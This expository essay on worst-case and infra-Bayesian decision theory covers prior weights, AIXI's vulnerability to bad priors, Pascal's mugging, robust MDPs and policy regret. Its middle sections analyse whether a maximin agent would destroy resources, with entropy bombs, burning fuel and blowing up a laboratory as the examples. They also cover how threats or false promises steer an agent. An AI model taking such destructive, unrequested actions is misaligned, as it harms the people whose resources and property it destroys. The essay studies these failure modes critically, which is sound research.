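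The agent could give the hypothesis that "anything may happen" a weight of 99 percent and would still act entirely on the remaining 1 percent. That seems reasonable to me only as a last resort, because nothing the agent does can guarantee it anything under that hypothesis.

### The meteor

Few disasters make all policies exactly equal in value. In an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, a reader imagined an agent playing a bandit game while a meteor might strike at any moment. If the meteor hits, winning the game is worthless, but saying goodbye to loved ones still has some value. The reader worried that a maximin agent would therefore spend much of its time saying goodbye.

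One of the theory's developers agreed that an agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would do this. An agent that gives the meteor hypothesis a prior weight of 5 percent behaves quite differently, as some invented utilities show.

| Policy | Worst case, normal game | Worst case, meteor possible | Pooled minimum | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play all day | 100 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
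| Say goodbyes all day | 10 | 5 | 5 | 9.75 |
| Call parents, then play | 99.9 | 3 | 3 | 95.055 |

The best choice is a day of goodbyes under the pooled rule, but a short phone call followed by the game under the weighted rule, because the call hardly lowers the payoff if the game is normal. Spending all day on goodbyes would be better than playing all day only if the meteor hypothesis had a weight of almost 95 percent.

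A low weight does not always make a hypothesis harmless, however. What matters is the weight multiplied by the difference that the agent's choice makes under that hypothesis. Suppose the agent could spend the day digging a shelter, which is worth 10 if the game is normal but secures 2,000 if the meteor is possible. Digging would score 109.5, and the agent would dig. (The same comparison determines whether an agent should burn energy to keep it out of nature's hands, which is the subject of the next section.)

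### Threats that do not drop out

Prior weights do not always protect against a hypothesis under which the agent must follow one exact sequence of actions or lose everything. Policies that follow the sequence score 1 under this hypothesis and all others score 0, so the hypothesis does not cancel out when policies are compared. If the agent holds only hypotheses of this kind, each with a different sequence, then each sequence's score equals the weight of its hypothesis, and the agent follows the one with the highest weight. Ten choices between two actions allow 1,024 sequences, so the highest weight may be only about 0.001. A tiny change in the prior could then make the agent follow a completely different sequence.

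Giving weight to more ordinary hypotheses helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to a hypothesis under which obeying a threat lowers its score by 0.02. Obeying then lowers its overall score by 0.018, so a weight of 0.03 on the threat is enough to make it obey. An opposite hypothesis, under which the agent loses everything if it obeys, would cancel the threat if it had the same weight, but the formula doesn't ensure that the weights are equal.

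Bayesian agents have the same problem. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent that gives every computable environment a positive prior weight and maximises expected reward. The weights depend on the choice of a universal Turing machine, the abstract computer on which the environments run as programs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computable policy, a bad choice of machine can make AIXI follow that policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so.

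Leike and Hutter's proof starts with any suitable prior and adds one environment to it. While the agent follows the chosen policy, the added environment behaves as the original prior predicts. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The added environment and the original prior are weighted in the ratio 1 to ε. With ε at 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the added environment has about 99 percent of the weight, so deviating is worth at most 0.0099. AIXI therefore follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Experience cannot change the weights while AIXI follows the policy, because the added environment and the original prior make identical predictions.

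Cohen and Hutter's safety proof relies on a very similar altered model. In their proof, the prospect of losing everything keeps the agent from causing unprecedented events, whereas here it makes the agent stick to an arbitrary habit.

The theorem also applies to infra-Bayesian agents, since a worst-case hypothesis can contain a single model, and a prior over single-model hypotheses is a Bayesian prior. Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component to AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one such component that helps. But an agent that explores has to defy the threat, and if the threat is real, the agent loses everything.

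Promises, like threats, can mislead an agent. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that can take an action with lower loss or one with higher loss, in a world where neither affects what it observes. Its observations spell out a Morse code message promising a long run of good observations if it takes the higher-loss action until a certain turn. The reward never comes, and a new message follows with an apology and another promise. A Bayesian agent may keep acting on such promises for much of its life if its prior favours hypotheses under which they are true and gives little weight to other hypotheses that would produce Morse code.

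An infra-Bayesian agent with a similar prior may fall for it too. If nature were free to choose the observations, it could do more harm by making them all bad than by sending messages, so the agent concludes that some constraint forces nature to send the messages and keep the promises. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent this in both kinds of agent, but nobody has shown that it does.

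### Why the worst case and not the best?

Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, accepted using a set of hypotheses without probabilities but asked why the agent should judge the set by its worst member. As far as he could tell, best-case reasoning would give all the same results if one adjusted the rest of the theory to match. Risk aversion also seemed to him an insufficient reason, since risk-averse people do not usually plan for the literal worst case.

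Kosoy conceded the point for problems in which a predictor foresees the agent's choice. Infra-Bayesians can model an accurate predictor by assigning an infinite reward to any wrong prediction, so that nature never chooses one. A best-case agent would behave the same way if wrong predictions carried an infinite penalty.

Kosoy's main answer was that only the worst case provides guarantees. The maximum over a set is only an upper limit on how well a policy can do, so an agent that looks at the best case under the open hypothesis chooses A because it could score 100, but may get nothing. Kosoy extends this to agents with many hypotheses. If the hypotheses are learnable, in a sense explained in a later section, a sufficiently patient agent secures about as much as the true hypothesis allows.

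In a single decision, prior weights weaken the worst-case guarantee. The agent that plays all day may get 0 if the meteor hypothesis is true, whereas saying goodbye would have guaranteed 5. With utilities between 0 and 1, the agent's worst case under a hypothesis of weight w can be up to (1 − w)/w below the best worst case available under that hypothesis, because the agent may accept that loss in exchange for gains under the other hypotheses. This limit is about 0.05 for a weight of 0.95, but for a weight of one half or less it is at least 1, which the loss could never exceed anyway.

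Even a firm guarantee is only a lower bound on performance. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If the sun comes out and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, it may already be doing better than its hypotheses guarantee, so the guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove. Kosoy replied that a sensible learning algorithm would touch the stove only to test a plausible hypothesis under which doing so might help. Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement that would forbid touching it. The first proposal failed, and Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove.

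Kosoy also cited an unpublished theorem in support of worst-case reasoning. It concerns an agent that has a series of requirements on its policy, each stronger than the one before, and wants to satisfy the strongest it can. According to the theorem, under some mild assumptions there is always a worst-case hypothesis for which maximising the score means satisfying the strongest achievable requirement. This would mean that worst-case reasoning can express almost any guarantee a designer might want. Others cannot check how mild the assumptions are until a proof is available, and even a proven theorem would not give someone who prefers a good average a reason to want guarantees.

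Shah was also unsure what facts about the world determine the set. Suppose a fair coin produces the even bits of a sequence, and another agent, who seems to favour 1 slightly, chooses the odd bits. A cautious person might bet a little on 1, but an agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits would never bet on them. The developers answered that the agent can hold more than one hypothesis. For example, under one hypothesis the odd bits could be anything, and under the other each is 1 with a probability of at least 0.6. A one-dollar bet on 1 at even odds has a worst-case expected payoff of −$1 under the first and $0.20 under the second, so a single bet is worthwhile only if the second has a weight above five-sixths. If the agent can bet repeatedly, it can try a few bets and stop if it keeps losing, which costs little under either hypothesis.

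## Whether a worst-case agent would destroy resources

An agent that digs a shelter because a meteor might strike still has the shelter afterwards. Worst-case reasoning can also seem to recommend pure waste, such as burning fuel so that nature cannot use it to do harm. This worry came up in the comments on the posts that introduced infra-Bayesianism. Diffractor and Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, use the name Murphy for whatever force picks the worst-case environment, and a reader wondered how an agent's own acts could limit what Murphy does next. (Diffractor is a pseudonym of Alexander Appel, according to adamShimi, who wrote a commentary on the posts.)

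### Rules that respond to the agent's acts

Some rules restrict nature in the same way whatever the agent does. If every other bit in a string must be 0, nature has fewer strings to choose from, but the agent cannot reduce the number further by flipping a bit. The rule about legal chess positions from the last section does not help either.

The reader thought of two kinds of rule under which the agent's acts do affect what nature can do. One kind limits the speed of change. If only one bit can change at each time step, an agent that flips a bit rules out every string that nature could reach on the next step only by flipping that bit back and changing another. The other kind makes every change use up a resource. In the reader's example, whenever the agent or nature flips a bit, it must also turn one of the first four bits from 1 to 0. This allows only four flips in total, so each flip the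 agent makes leaves nature with one fewer.

A scoring rule shows why this might encourage waste. Suppose the string also contains ten scoring bits and some worthless bits. Each scoring bit is worth a point if it ends as 1, and eight of them start as 1. The agent makes all its flips before nature makes any.

| What the agent flips | Points before nature moves | Flips left for nature | Worst-case points |
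|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Two scoring bits, from 0 to 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Four worthless bits | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Two scoring bits and two worthless bits | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent's best plan wastes half the supply of flips. Flipping a worthless bit raises the worst-case score by one point because it leaves nature one fewer flip to turn off a scoring bit. Flipping a scoring bit to 1 raises it by two because the agent also gains a point. The agent therefore makes all the useful flips first and wastes only those left over.

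A constraint can guide a maximin agent whenever it makes the worst-case value of one act higher than that of another. Most of the ways this can happen involve no shared supply, so the agent need not have the general preference for destroying resources that the reader feared. In Ellsberg's urn, the rule that 30 of the balls are red gives a bet on red a better worst case than a bet on black, and the bet uses nothing up. Even the rule about alternate bits helps an agent that can bet on them, because a bet on 0 at those positions always wins.

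### From spent bits to entropy bombs

The reader then extended the argument by treating nature as a real agent, a hidden superintelligence far more capable than any human that wants the worst possible outcome. For every act there is a hypothesis under which this being turns all the local energy into a hellscape if the decision-maker performs that act. The reader accepted that such threats cancel out when they apply equally to every act. But the being would have to obey physics and would need energy to do its damage, so a decision-maker who wasted energy would make the worst outcome less bad. The reader also reasoned that preventing the worst possible act should be worth as much as enabling the best possible one. The argument ended with "entropy-bombs", presumably devices that turn as much usable energy as possible into useless heat.

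One of the theory's developers replied that the reader should have worked with the formula instead of reasoning about Murphy as a character, because Murphy is only a name for the minimum. The character is a popular teaching device, and *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* describes Murphy as a "malevolent deity" who wants the agent to suffer the greatest possible loss over its lifetime. The description is harmless unless readers start to ask what resources Murphy needs and how the agent could deny them.

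In the formula, the agent fixes the set of models before it acts, so burning fuel removes none of them. Each model already describes what happens if the agent burns the fuel and what happens if it doesn't. Burning is the better act only if its lowest expected utility over those models is higher. For that to be true, the hypothesis must include a rule that makes the possible harm depend on the remaining energy, and it must guarantee that burning is reasonably safe. If nature could also choose the effects of burning, the fire itself could cause the disaster, and the hypothesis would no longer give the agent a reason to burn the fuel.

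The values of preventing the worst outcome and enabling the best one depend on the agent's utility function and on how much weight it gives to the hypotheses under which each is possible. The formula therefore doesn't support the claim that preventing the worst is worth as much as enabling the best. If an agent burns its fuel to guard against an adversary that doesn't exist, it loses the fuel and gains no protection.

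### How much weight the hostile hypothesis needs

The developer then worked through a case with two hypotheses. Under the hostile hypothesis, which has weight ζ₀, things can go very badly when energy is plentiful, but scarce energy limits the damage. Under the normal hypothesis, which has weight ζ₁, the world behaves roughly as expected. The agent can burn energy freely or act normally. Acting normally is worth 0 in the worst case under the hostile hypothesis and 1 under the normal one. Burning energy is worth x₀ under the hostile hypothesis and x₁ under the normal one.

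Burning therefore scores ζ₀x₀ + ζ₁x₁, and acting normally scores ζ₀ · 0 + ζ₁ · 1 = ζ₁. Acting normally is at least as good when ζ₁ ≥ ζ₀x₀ + ζ₁x₁, which rearranges to

**ζ₁(1 − x₁) ≥ ζ₀x₀.**

The left side is the loss burning would cause if the world is normal, and the right side is the loss it would prevent if the world is hostile, each multiplied by the weight of its hypothesis.

If burning leaves the agent equally well off under both hypotheses, so that x₀ = x₁ = x, and the two weights add to 1, the condition becomes ζ₀ ≤ 1 − x. With x at 0.2, burning is the better choice only if the hostile hypothesis has weight above 0.8. With x at 0.9, a weight just above 0.1 is enough, because the agent then gives up very little by burning.

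An agent that pools the two hypotheses into one set has a worst case of 0 if it acts normally and 0.2 if it burns, so it burns. It would burn even if doing so guaranteed only 0.001. The reader's argument is correct for this kind of agent.

The developer suspected that a third plan would be best, in which the agent acts normally and starts burning energy only if things begin to go wrong. Suppose this plan is worth 1 under the normal hypothesis and 0.1 under the hostile one, since some damage happens before the agent reacts. With x still at 0.2, the plan beats acting normally throughout at any positive ζ₀, and it beats burning at once if ζ₀ is below about 0.89. But this advantage over acting normally depends on the hostile hypothesis guaranteeing some warning. If nature can hide the danger until it is too late to respond, the plan is worth 0 under that hypothesis, the same as acting normally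 throughout.

Another reader raised a similar worry about an agent that understands most of physics but not one particle. If somebody used a badly programmed, insecure computer to process data from an experiment on that particle, the reader expected the agent to assume that the data had taken over the computer and turned it into a hostile superintelligence, and to blow up the laboratory in response. One of the developers answered that infra-Bayesian agents do not begin with complete Knightian uncertainty and then gradually reduce it. Their prior can include hypotheses that treat the particle's behaviour as harmless noise.

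That reply removes the assumption that the agent must expect an attack, but the agent might still give the hostile hypothesis too much weight. Suppose destroying the laboratory is worth 0.7 under either hypothesis, while leaving it alone is worth 1 if the data are harmless and 0 if they are not. Destruction then beats inaction once the hostile hypothesis has a weight above 0.3, which an agent with a poor prior could easily exceed. But if unplugging the computer works under every model of the hostile hypothesis and is worth 0.99 either way, the agent never destroys the laboratory and instead unplugs the computer once the weight is above 0.01.

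### Energy that can be used, burned or left

The two-hypothesis case treats burning as a single decision about all the agent's energy. A more detailed model, offered only as an illustration, treats each unit separately. The agent has ten units of energy and can use at most six productively. It gains 1 for each unit it uses and loses k for each unit it burns. Each unit it neither uses nor burns is worth w under the normal hypothesis, for example because the agent can use it later, and −c under the hostile hypothesis, because nature turns it against the agent.

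A unit that the agent uses is just as unavailable to nature as one that the agent burns. Since using a unit yields 1 and burning it costs k, the agent never burns anything it could use, however suspicious it is. Only the four surplus units are in question. Leaving one of them scores (1 − ζ₀)w − ζ₀c and burning it scores −k, so the agent burns the surplus only if

**ζ₀c − (1 − ζ₀)w > k.**

With c = w = 0.5 and k = 0.1, the left side is ζ₀ − 0.5, so the agent destroys the surplus only if ζ₀ is above 0.6. The table compares four plans at two weights.

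| Plan | Normal case | Hostile case | Score if ζ₀ = 0.1 | Score if ζ₀ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use 6, leave 4 | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Use 6, burn 4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Leave all 10 | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Burn all 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Burning everything, the closest thing here to an entropy bomb, is much worse at any weight than using six units and burning the other four. An agent with one pooled set compares plans only by their worst cases, so it prefers using six and burning four (worst case 5.6) to using six and leaving four (worst case 4).

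A cap on the probability of harm can make even a pooled agent leave the surplus alone, just as a cap on the chance of a crash let Harsanyi's New Yorker take the flight. Suppose that in every model in the agent's set, the chance that a leftover unit is turned against it is at most p. The worst-case value of leaving the unit is then (1 − p)w − pc, the earlier expression with p in place of ζ₀. With the same numbers, the agent burns the surplus only if p is above 0.6. Someone who keeps a can of petrol in the garage relies on a very low cap of this sort.

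Protecting the surplus is usually better than destroying it. If a lock lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2 per unit and reliably keeps the energy for later use, a locked unit is worth 0.3 under both hypotheses, while a burned one is worth −0.1. The agent then has no reason to burn anything. It locks up the surplus if ζ₀ is above 0.2 and leaves it unlocked otherwise. Burning lowers the payoff by only 0.1 per unit, but any lock that lowers it by less than 0.6 is still preferable, because the agent keeps something worth 0.5. The lock has to work under every model in the hostile hypothesis, since it is worthless under any model that lets nature open it without penalty.

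The model also assumes that harm grows steadily with the amount of energy left. If a single unit were enough for nature to do all the damage it could ever do, burning three of the four surplus units would achieve nothing. The same is true if nature has a supply that the agent cannot touch. An agent that cannot switch off the sun gains nothing by burning its coal under a hypothesis that lets nature do its worst with sunlight. (The section on physical laws and budgets discusses fixed limits on nature's supplies.)

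Another assumption is that useful consumption leaves nothing dangerous behind. This is reasonable for fuel that heats a house, but a factory built with the same energy might be used against its owner. If each used unit could cause harm h in the hostile case, using it would be worth 1 − ζ₀h on average, and the agent would prefer to burn the unit rather than use it once ζ₀h exceeded 1.1. This never happens if h is at most 1.

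The reader's worry is therefore justified for an agent that relies entirely on one hostile set, with no cap on the probability of harm, and has surplus energy that it can neither use nor protect at a smaller loss than burning it. The harm must also depend on how much of that energy remains, and it must exceed the loss from burning it. Where ordinary weights on hypotheses lead to the same act, burning the energy does not seem irrational. Firefighters, for example, burn vegetation in the path of a wildfire because they are confident that the fire is coming, that it will do less damage with less fuel, and that they have no better way to stop it.

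### Pascal's mugging

Towards the end of the exchange, the first reader asked whether the whole problem was just a version of Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, an unarmed stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens to use supernatural powers to cause enormous harm if the victim refuses. The victim thinks the stranger's claim to have such powers is almost certainly false. But if the threatened loss is a quadrillion units of utility and the claim has a one in a trillion chance of being true, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 units, far more than a wallet is worth. The essayist Gwern describes the mugging as a general problem in decision theory, in which an agent accepts a deal that seems worthless. Gwern divides the problem into a flaw in how the agent forms its beliefs and the question of how anyone should treat very large payoffs with very low probabilities.

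The energy model has the same weakness if nothing limits c, the harm that nature can do with one leftover unit. The agent burns energy when ζ₀ exceeds (k + w)/(c + w). With k and w as before, this threshold falls from 0.6 when c is 0.5 to about 0.012 when c is 50, and to about one in eight million when c is five million. Prior weights help only if the agent's weight on the hostile hypothesis falls at least as fast as the threatened harm grows.

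A pooled agent is even easier to exploit than a Bayesian. A mugger who threatens a Bayesian must make the stakes large enough to offset the threat's tiny probability, but with a pooled agent he only has to get the hypothesis that the threat is real into the set. The agent will then burn its surplus whenever the threatened loss per unit, c, is greater than k, so a threat of 0.11 a unit is enough.

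The standard way to limit such threats is to bound the utility function. Diffractor and Kosoy do this in their construction, rescaling utility to run from 0 to 1. In the two-hypothesis case, burning can then prevent a loss of at most 1, so the agent can prefer it only if ζ₀ exceeds ζ₁(1 − x₁). If x₁ is 0.2, ζ₀ must be above 0.44, however severe the threat.

This protects against large demands, but a threat with a very small demand can still succeed at a low weight, like the one in the last section, where obeying lowered utility by only 0.02. The bound also has to be fairly close to everyday stakes. Suppose that utilities run from −1,000,000 to 1, that a normal day is worth 1, or 0.2 if the agent burns its energy, and that burning raises the worst hostile outcome from −1,000,000 to −500,000. Burning gains 500,000 if the hostile hypothesis is true and loses 0.8 if it is false, so the agent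 burns if that hypothesis has a weight above about 1.6 in a million. Rescaling the utilities to a smaller range preserves their proportions, so it doesn't change this threshold.

A tighter bound makes the agent turn down some very attractive gambles. If its present situation is worth 0.99 on a scale with a maximum of 1, it will refuse a gamble with a 2 percent risk of dropping to 0, whatever the possible benefit, because the gamble is worth at most 0.98.

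Another defence is the evidence that stored energy can prevent disasters, such as running out of fuel in a hard winter. The agent should therefore also have hypotheses in which burning its reserves causes a large loss. It will keep its reserves if that loss, multiplied by its weight, is at least as large as the harm from a hidden enemy, multiplied by the enemy's weight. The formula doesn't guarantee this, but experience supports giving more weight to the shortage hypotheses. People have often run short of energy and have never encountered a hidden superintelligence that uses surplus fuel.

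### Worlds worse than disorder

A reader with a background in theoretical physics proposed interpreting Murphy instead as the tendency of things to run down. Left alone, the world drifts towards thermodynamic equilibrium, a state in which no usable energy remains and which has a low value for most purposes. But the reader noted a flaw in this interpretation, since some worlds are worse than disorder and adding disorder would improve them. For example, a minefield left over from a war can be worse than a blasted wasteland, and a student who scores below 20 percent on a quiz with five options per question would do better by guessing at random.

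The reader presented this as a problem for infra-Bayesianism, but the theory does not equate nature with entropy. Its decision rule takes the minimum over every model in the set, including any that describe worlds worse than disorder, and recommends disorder when disorder has the best worst case.

The quiz is an example of the two-hypothesis case. Suppose a student's beliefs are either all correct or all wrong. Answering from those beliefs scores 1 if they are correct and 0 if they are wrong. Random guessing scores 0.2 on average in both cases, provided that nature sets the answers without seeing the guesses, so it has the same values as burning energy when x is 0.2. A student who weighs the two hypotheses should guess only if the second has a weight above 0.8. A student who pools them should always guess, because the worst-case average score is 0.2 for guessing and 0 for answering from beliefs.

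The comparison also shows that the most extreme version of the entropy-bomb argument works only if the agent considers something worse than total disorder possible. If disorder is already the worst outcome it considers, a bomb that ruins everything only brings that outcome about and can't improve the worst case. Smaller acts of destruction don't need this assumption, because a firebreak can save the rest of the forest even if the worst possible outcome is that the whole forest burns.

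An agent with good evidence that its world is already worse than disorder does not need worst-case reasoning to justify adding disorder. For example, someone who knows that a field is mined but cannot map the mines may sensibly set off explosions all over it, and a Bayesian with the same evidence would do so too.

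## What nature knows and when it chooses

In the quiz from the last section, random guessing scores 0.2 on average only if nature sets the answers without seeing the guesses. If nature saw them first, it could make every guess wrong. Timing matters even more in decisions with many steps, because nature may be able to change its choice along the way, and the agent may be able to learn what that choice was.

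### Two coins

Suppose an agent guesses the outcome of 1,000 coin tosses and earns 1 for each correct guess. On every toss, the chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7. One type of coin keeps the same chance of heads throughout, but the agent does not know whether it is 0.3 or 0.7. Another type has a hidden mechanism that chooses between the two before each toss, and its choice may depend on the agent's policy and everything that has happened so far.

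The agent can learn the bias of the first coin. It could guess at random for 100 tosses and then always guess the side that came up more often. That side will be the wrong one in fewer than one run in 10,000, so the agent can expect about 50 correct guesses in the first 100 tosses and about 630 in the other 900. Its worst case is about 680.

Past tosses of the second coin don't help the agent predict the next one. The mechanism can bias the coin against whichever side the agent is more likely to guess, so no policy can guarantee more than 500 correct guesses on average. Guessing at random every time guarantees that average. Aryal and colleagues used this second kind of uncertainty in their first bandit problem, which is why their agent never switched arms.

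Both coins have the same two possible biases, but their sets of models differ because a model describes the whole sequence of tosses. The first coin, whose bias never changes, has two models. The second has at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰, one for each possible sequence of biases. Requiring the second coin's bias to stay fixed would constrain nature to only two of these models.

### Robust Markov decision processes

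Operations researchers study problems like these as robust Markov decision processes, or robust MDPs. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, and the agent picks an action in each state it reaches. The state and action determine the transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of each possible next state. Each step may bring a reward. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

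In a robust MDP, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities P belong to some set. It chooses the policy that maximises

**the minimum, over all P in the set, of the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,**

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions. In the standard version, nature picks P once, after seeing the policy but before the first step, and can never change it.

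A small example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how much that last condition matters. The agent starts at a crossroads with two actions. One step later it is in either a good state, with a reward of 1, or a bad state, with a reward of 0. From either state it returns to the crossroads and chooses again. The first action leads to the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so if p is 0 or 1, exactly one action leads there.

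When γ is 0.9, an agent that always reaches the good state earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, which is 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. The table gives the highest worst-case value the agent can secure under different assumptions about nature.

| What nature may do | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| Fix p at 0 or 1 and tell the agent which | 4.74 |
| Fix p at 0 or 1 in secret | 4.29 |
| Fix p at 0, ½ or 1 in secret | 2.37 |
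| Choose p again at each visit, 0 or 1, knowing the policy | 2.37 |
| Choose p at each visit, 0 or 1, after seeing the action | 0 |

When p is **fixed and secret**, the agent tosses a fair coin to choose its first action. The outcome of that action shows which action is right, so the agent chooses correctly on every later visit. For example, if the first action led to the good state, p must be 1. The first visit is worth half of 0.9, or 0.45, and the later visits are worth 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 3.84, for a total of about 4.29. No policy can guarantee more, because under at least one of the two values of p, the agent's first choice has at most an even chance of being right.

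Not knowing p therefore lowers the agent's payoff by only 0.45. For a more patient agent, the loss is a small fraction of the total. With γ at 0.99, an agent that knows p gets about 49.7, and not knowing p lowers that by about 0.5.

If nature can also choose p = ½, it can make both actions lead to the good state half the time. Every policy then earns half of 4.74, or 2.37, so no policy can guarantee more. Tossing a coin at every visit guarantees 2.37 for any p, so 2.37 is the best worst case.

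This is consistent with the first section, where adding weighted averages of models to a set never changed the worst case, because p = ½ is not an average of the models p = 0 and p = 1. In that average, a single toss at the start decides which action is right on every visit, so the agent learns which one it is on its first visit. When p is ½, chance decides the outcome independently at each visit, so the agent can't learn from earlier visits which action will be right.

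Grand-Clément proves that an optimal policy can ignore the past if the set of transition probabilities is closed and convex and nature can choose separately at each state. Under these conditions, the agent cannot improve its worst-case outcome by learning.

The agent still has reason to learn. The policy that tosses one coin and then follows the evidence also has a worst case of 2.37 when p may be ½, and it earns 4.29 if p is 0 or 1. The maximin rule ranks this policy equal to tossing a coin at every visit. But if the agent gives any positive prior weight to the hypothesis that p is 0 or 1, and the rest to the hypothesis that p is ½, the policy that learns scores higher.

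**Choosing again at each visit.** Here p is again either 0 or 1, but nature picks it anew each time the agent returns to the crossroads. Nature knows the policy and the history, but not the action the agent is about to take. If the agent is more likely to take the first action, nature sets p to 0, and otherwise it sets p to 1. The agent then reaches the good state at most half the time, and it can guarantee half by tossing a coin at every visit.

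Learning is harmful against this kind of nature. An agent that tosses a coin once and then trusts the result is predictable from its second visit on, so nature can send it to the bad state every time. In the worst case, the agent gets only the 0.45 from its first visit.

If nature can choose the state after seeing the agent's action, it chooses the bad state whatever the action was, and the agent earns nothing. The same problem arises when nature fills an urn after the player's coin has landed.

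Nature's freedom to change its choice can matter even when the agent has no decision to make. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and a single action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. Nature chooses the probability that the next state is the first one, which must be the same from both states. If nature has to fix this probability for good, no value makes the agent move every time, and with γ = 0.9 the agent earns at least about 4.99. The agent earns nothing if nature can alternate between 0 and 1, because nature can then move it at every step.

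### When it helps to randomise

In an ordinary MDP, the agent never needs to randomize, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. But in the crossroads example, when nature chooses p again at each visit, the agent's worst case falls from 2.37 to 0 if it can't randomize.

Choosing by coin toss helps there because the expected payoffs of both actions depend on the same probability, p. Nature cannot make the first action bad without making the second one good, so mixing the two is a hedge, as it was for bets on black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn. If nature can choose the probabilities separately for each action, or can see the action first, it can give each action its worst case. A mixture is then worth the weighted average of those worst cases, which is never more than the better of the two.

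The agent's best strategy may be to randomize between two actions with unequal probabilities. In a third example of Grand-Clément's, the discount factor γ is ½ and the agent keeps trying to leave a waiting state. The first action succeeds with probability p and then earns 1. The second succeeds with probability 1 − p and then earns 2. Nature may fix p anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent does best by taking the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, which guarantees it about 0.85. It tries the second action less often because it needs fewer successes there to earn the same amount.

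### Solving the problem one step at a time

A policy that can depend on the whole history is hard to search for directly because the number of histories grows exponentially with time. The standard shortcut is dynamic programming, which assigns each state a value and computes the best action there from the values of the possible next states.

Let v be the value of being at the crossroads and q the chance of reaching the good state from there. The agent collects an average reward of q one step later and returns to the crossroads one step after that, so v = 0.9 × (q + 0.9v). If the agent picks its odds to maximise q and nature then picks p to minimise it, q is ½ and v is 2.37. This value is correct if nature chooses p again at each visit. If p is fixed at 0 or 1, it is much too low, because the agent can secure 4.29.

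Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this shortcut is valid. The agent and nature can each base their choices on one of three levels of information: the whole history, the current state and the date, or the current state alone. They combined the nine resulting pairs with assumptions about whether the agent may randomise and what sort of set nature chooses from, which gave 36 cases.

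The shortcut is valid in 31 of them. It can fail in the other five, where one choice by nature affects several actions at once, as p does at the crossroads.

| May the agent randomise? | The agent's choice depends on | Nature's choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with a set that is not convex | Whole history | State alone |
| Yes, with a set that is not convex | State and date | State alone |
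| No | Whole history | State alone |
| No | Whole history | State and date |
| No | State and date | State alone |

In every row, the agent can use information that nature cannot. When nature can use at least as much information as the agent, the shortcut is always valid, even if the set is not convex.

Wang and colleagues link the failures to the agent's ability to learn about nature by trying out actions. The crossroads with p fixed at 0 or 1 is a clear case. But an agent can also exploit a fixed p without learning anything. Suppose it may not toss coins and alternates between the two actions, starting with the first. It is then right on every other visit, and earns about 2.62 if p is 1 and 2.12 if p is 0. Dynamic programming without coin tosses would value the crossroads at 0, because it lets nature choose p against each action in turn.

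They also prove that the shortcut is valid for every combination of information if the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference to the one-step problem. The order matters at the crossroads when p is limited to 0 and 1. The agent reaches the good state half the time if it must choose its odds first, and every time if it can see p first. Adding p = ½ closes the gap, because the agent then reaches the good state only half the time in the worst case, even if it sees p first.

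These results give modellers an incentive to assume a stronger nature, because it can make the mathematics easier. Grand-Clément points out that optimal policies are simpler when nature can choose again at each visit than when it must choose once. But if p is fixed at 0 or 1 at the crossroads, an agent that assumes the stronger nature may settle for 2.37 when it could have had 4.29.

It is better to base the choice on what the modeller knows about the real environment. Wang and colleagues suggest a fixed nature when the environment differs from the agent's training simulator only in its transition probabilities. If the environment also contains hidden variables that the simulator leaves out, the agent will seem to see behaviour that depends on the past, and a nature that can use the whole history is a better model. For a fixed nature, they give a learning policy whose performance approaches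 the optimum as γ approaches 1.

### Opponents that react to past actions

Learning theorists usually measure a learner by its regret, the difference between its total loss and that of the best single action in hindsight. The standard definition takes the losses for each action in each round as given and counts only how a different choice would have changed the learner's loss in that round. This makes sense if the adversary is oblivious, meaning that it fixes all the losses in advance. If the adversary reacts to what the learner does, different actions would also have changed the losses in later rounds, and the standard definition ignores this effect.

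Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure called policy regret to deal with this. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the actions x₁ to xₜ. The policy regret over T rounds is

**the sum of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − the lowest possible sum of fₜ(x, …, x),**

where both sums run over all T rounds and the second uses the best single action x. The comparison is with a learner who took x from the very beginning and faced the adversary's reactions to that. Against an oblivious adversary, the two kinds of regret are equal.

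Standard regret and policy regret can differ widely, as in a game where a learner chooses between left and right for 1,000 rounds. The first round carries no loss. If the learner goes left in that round, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, and if it goes right, it loses nothing in any later round. A learner that starts by going left has a standard regret of zero, because both choices carried the same loss in each round it faced. Its policy regret is 999, because going right from the start would have avoided all the later losses.

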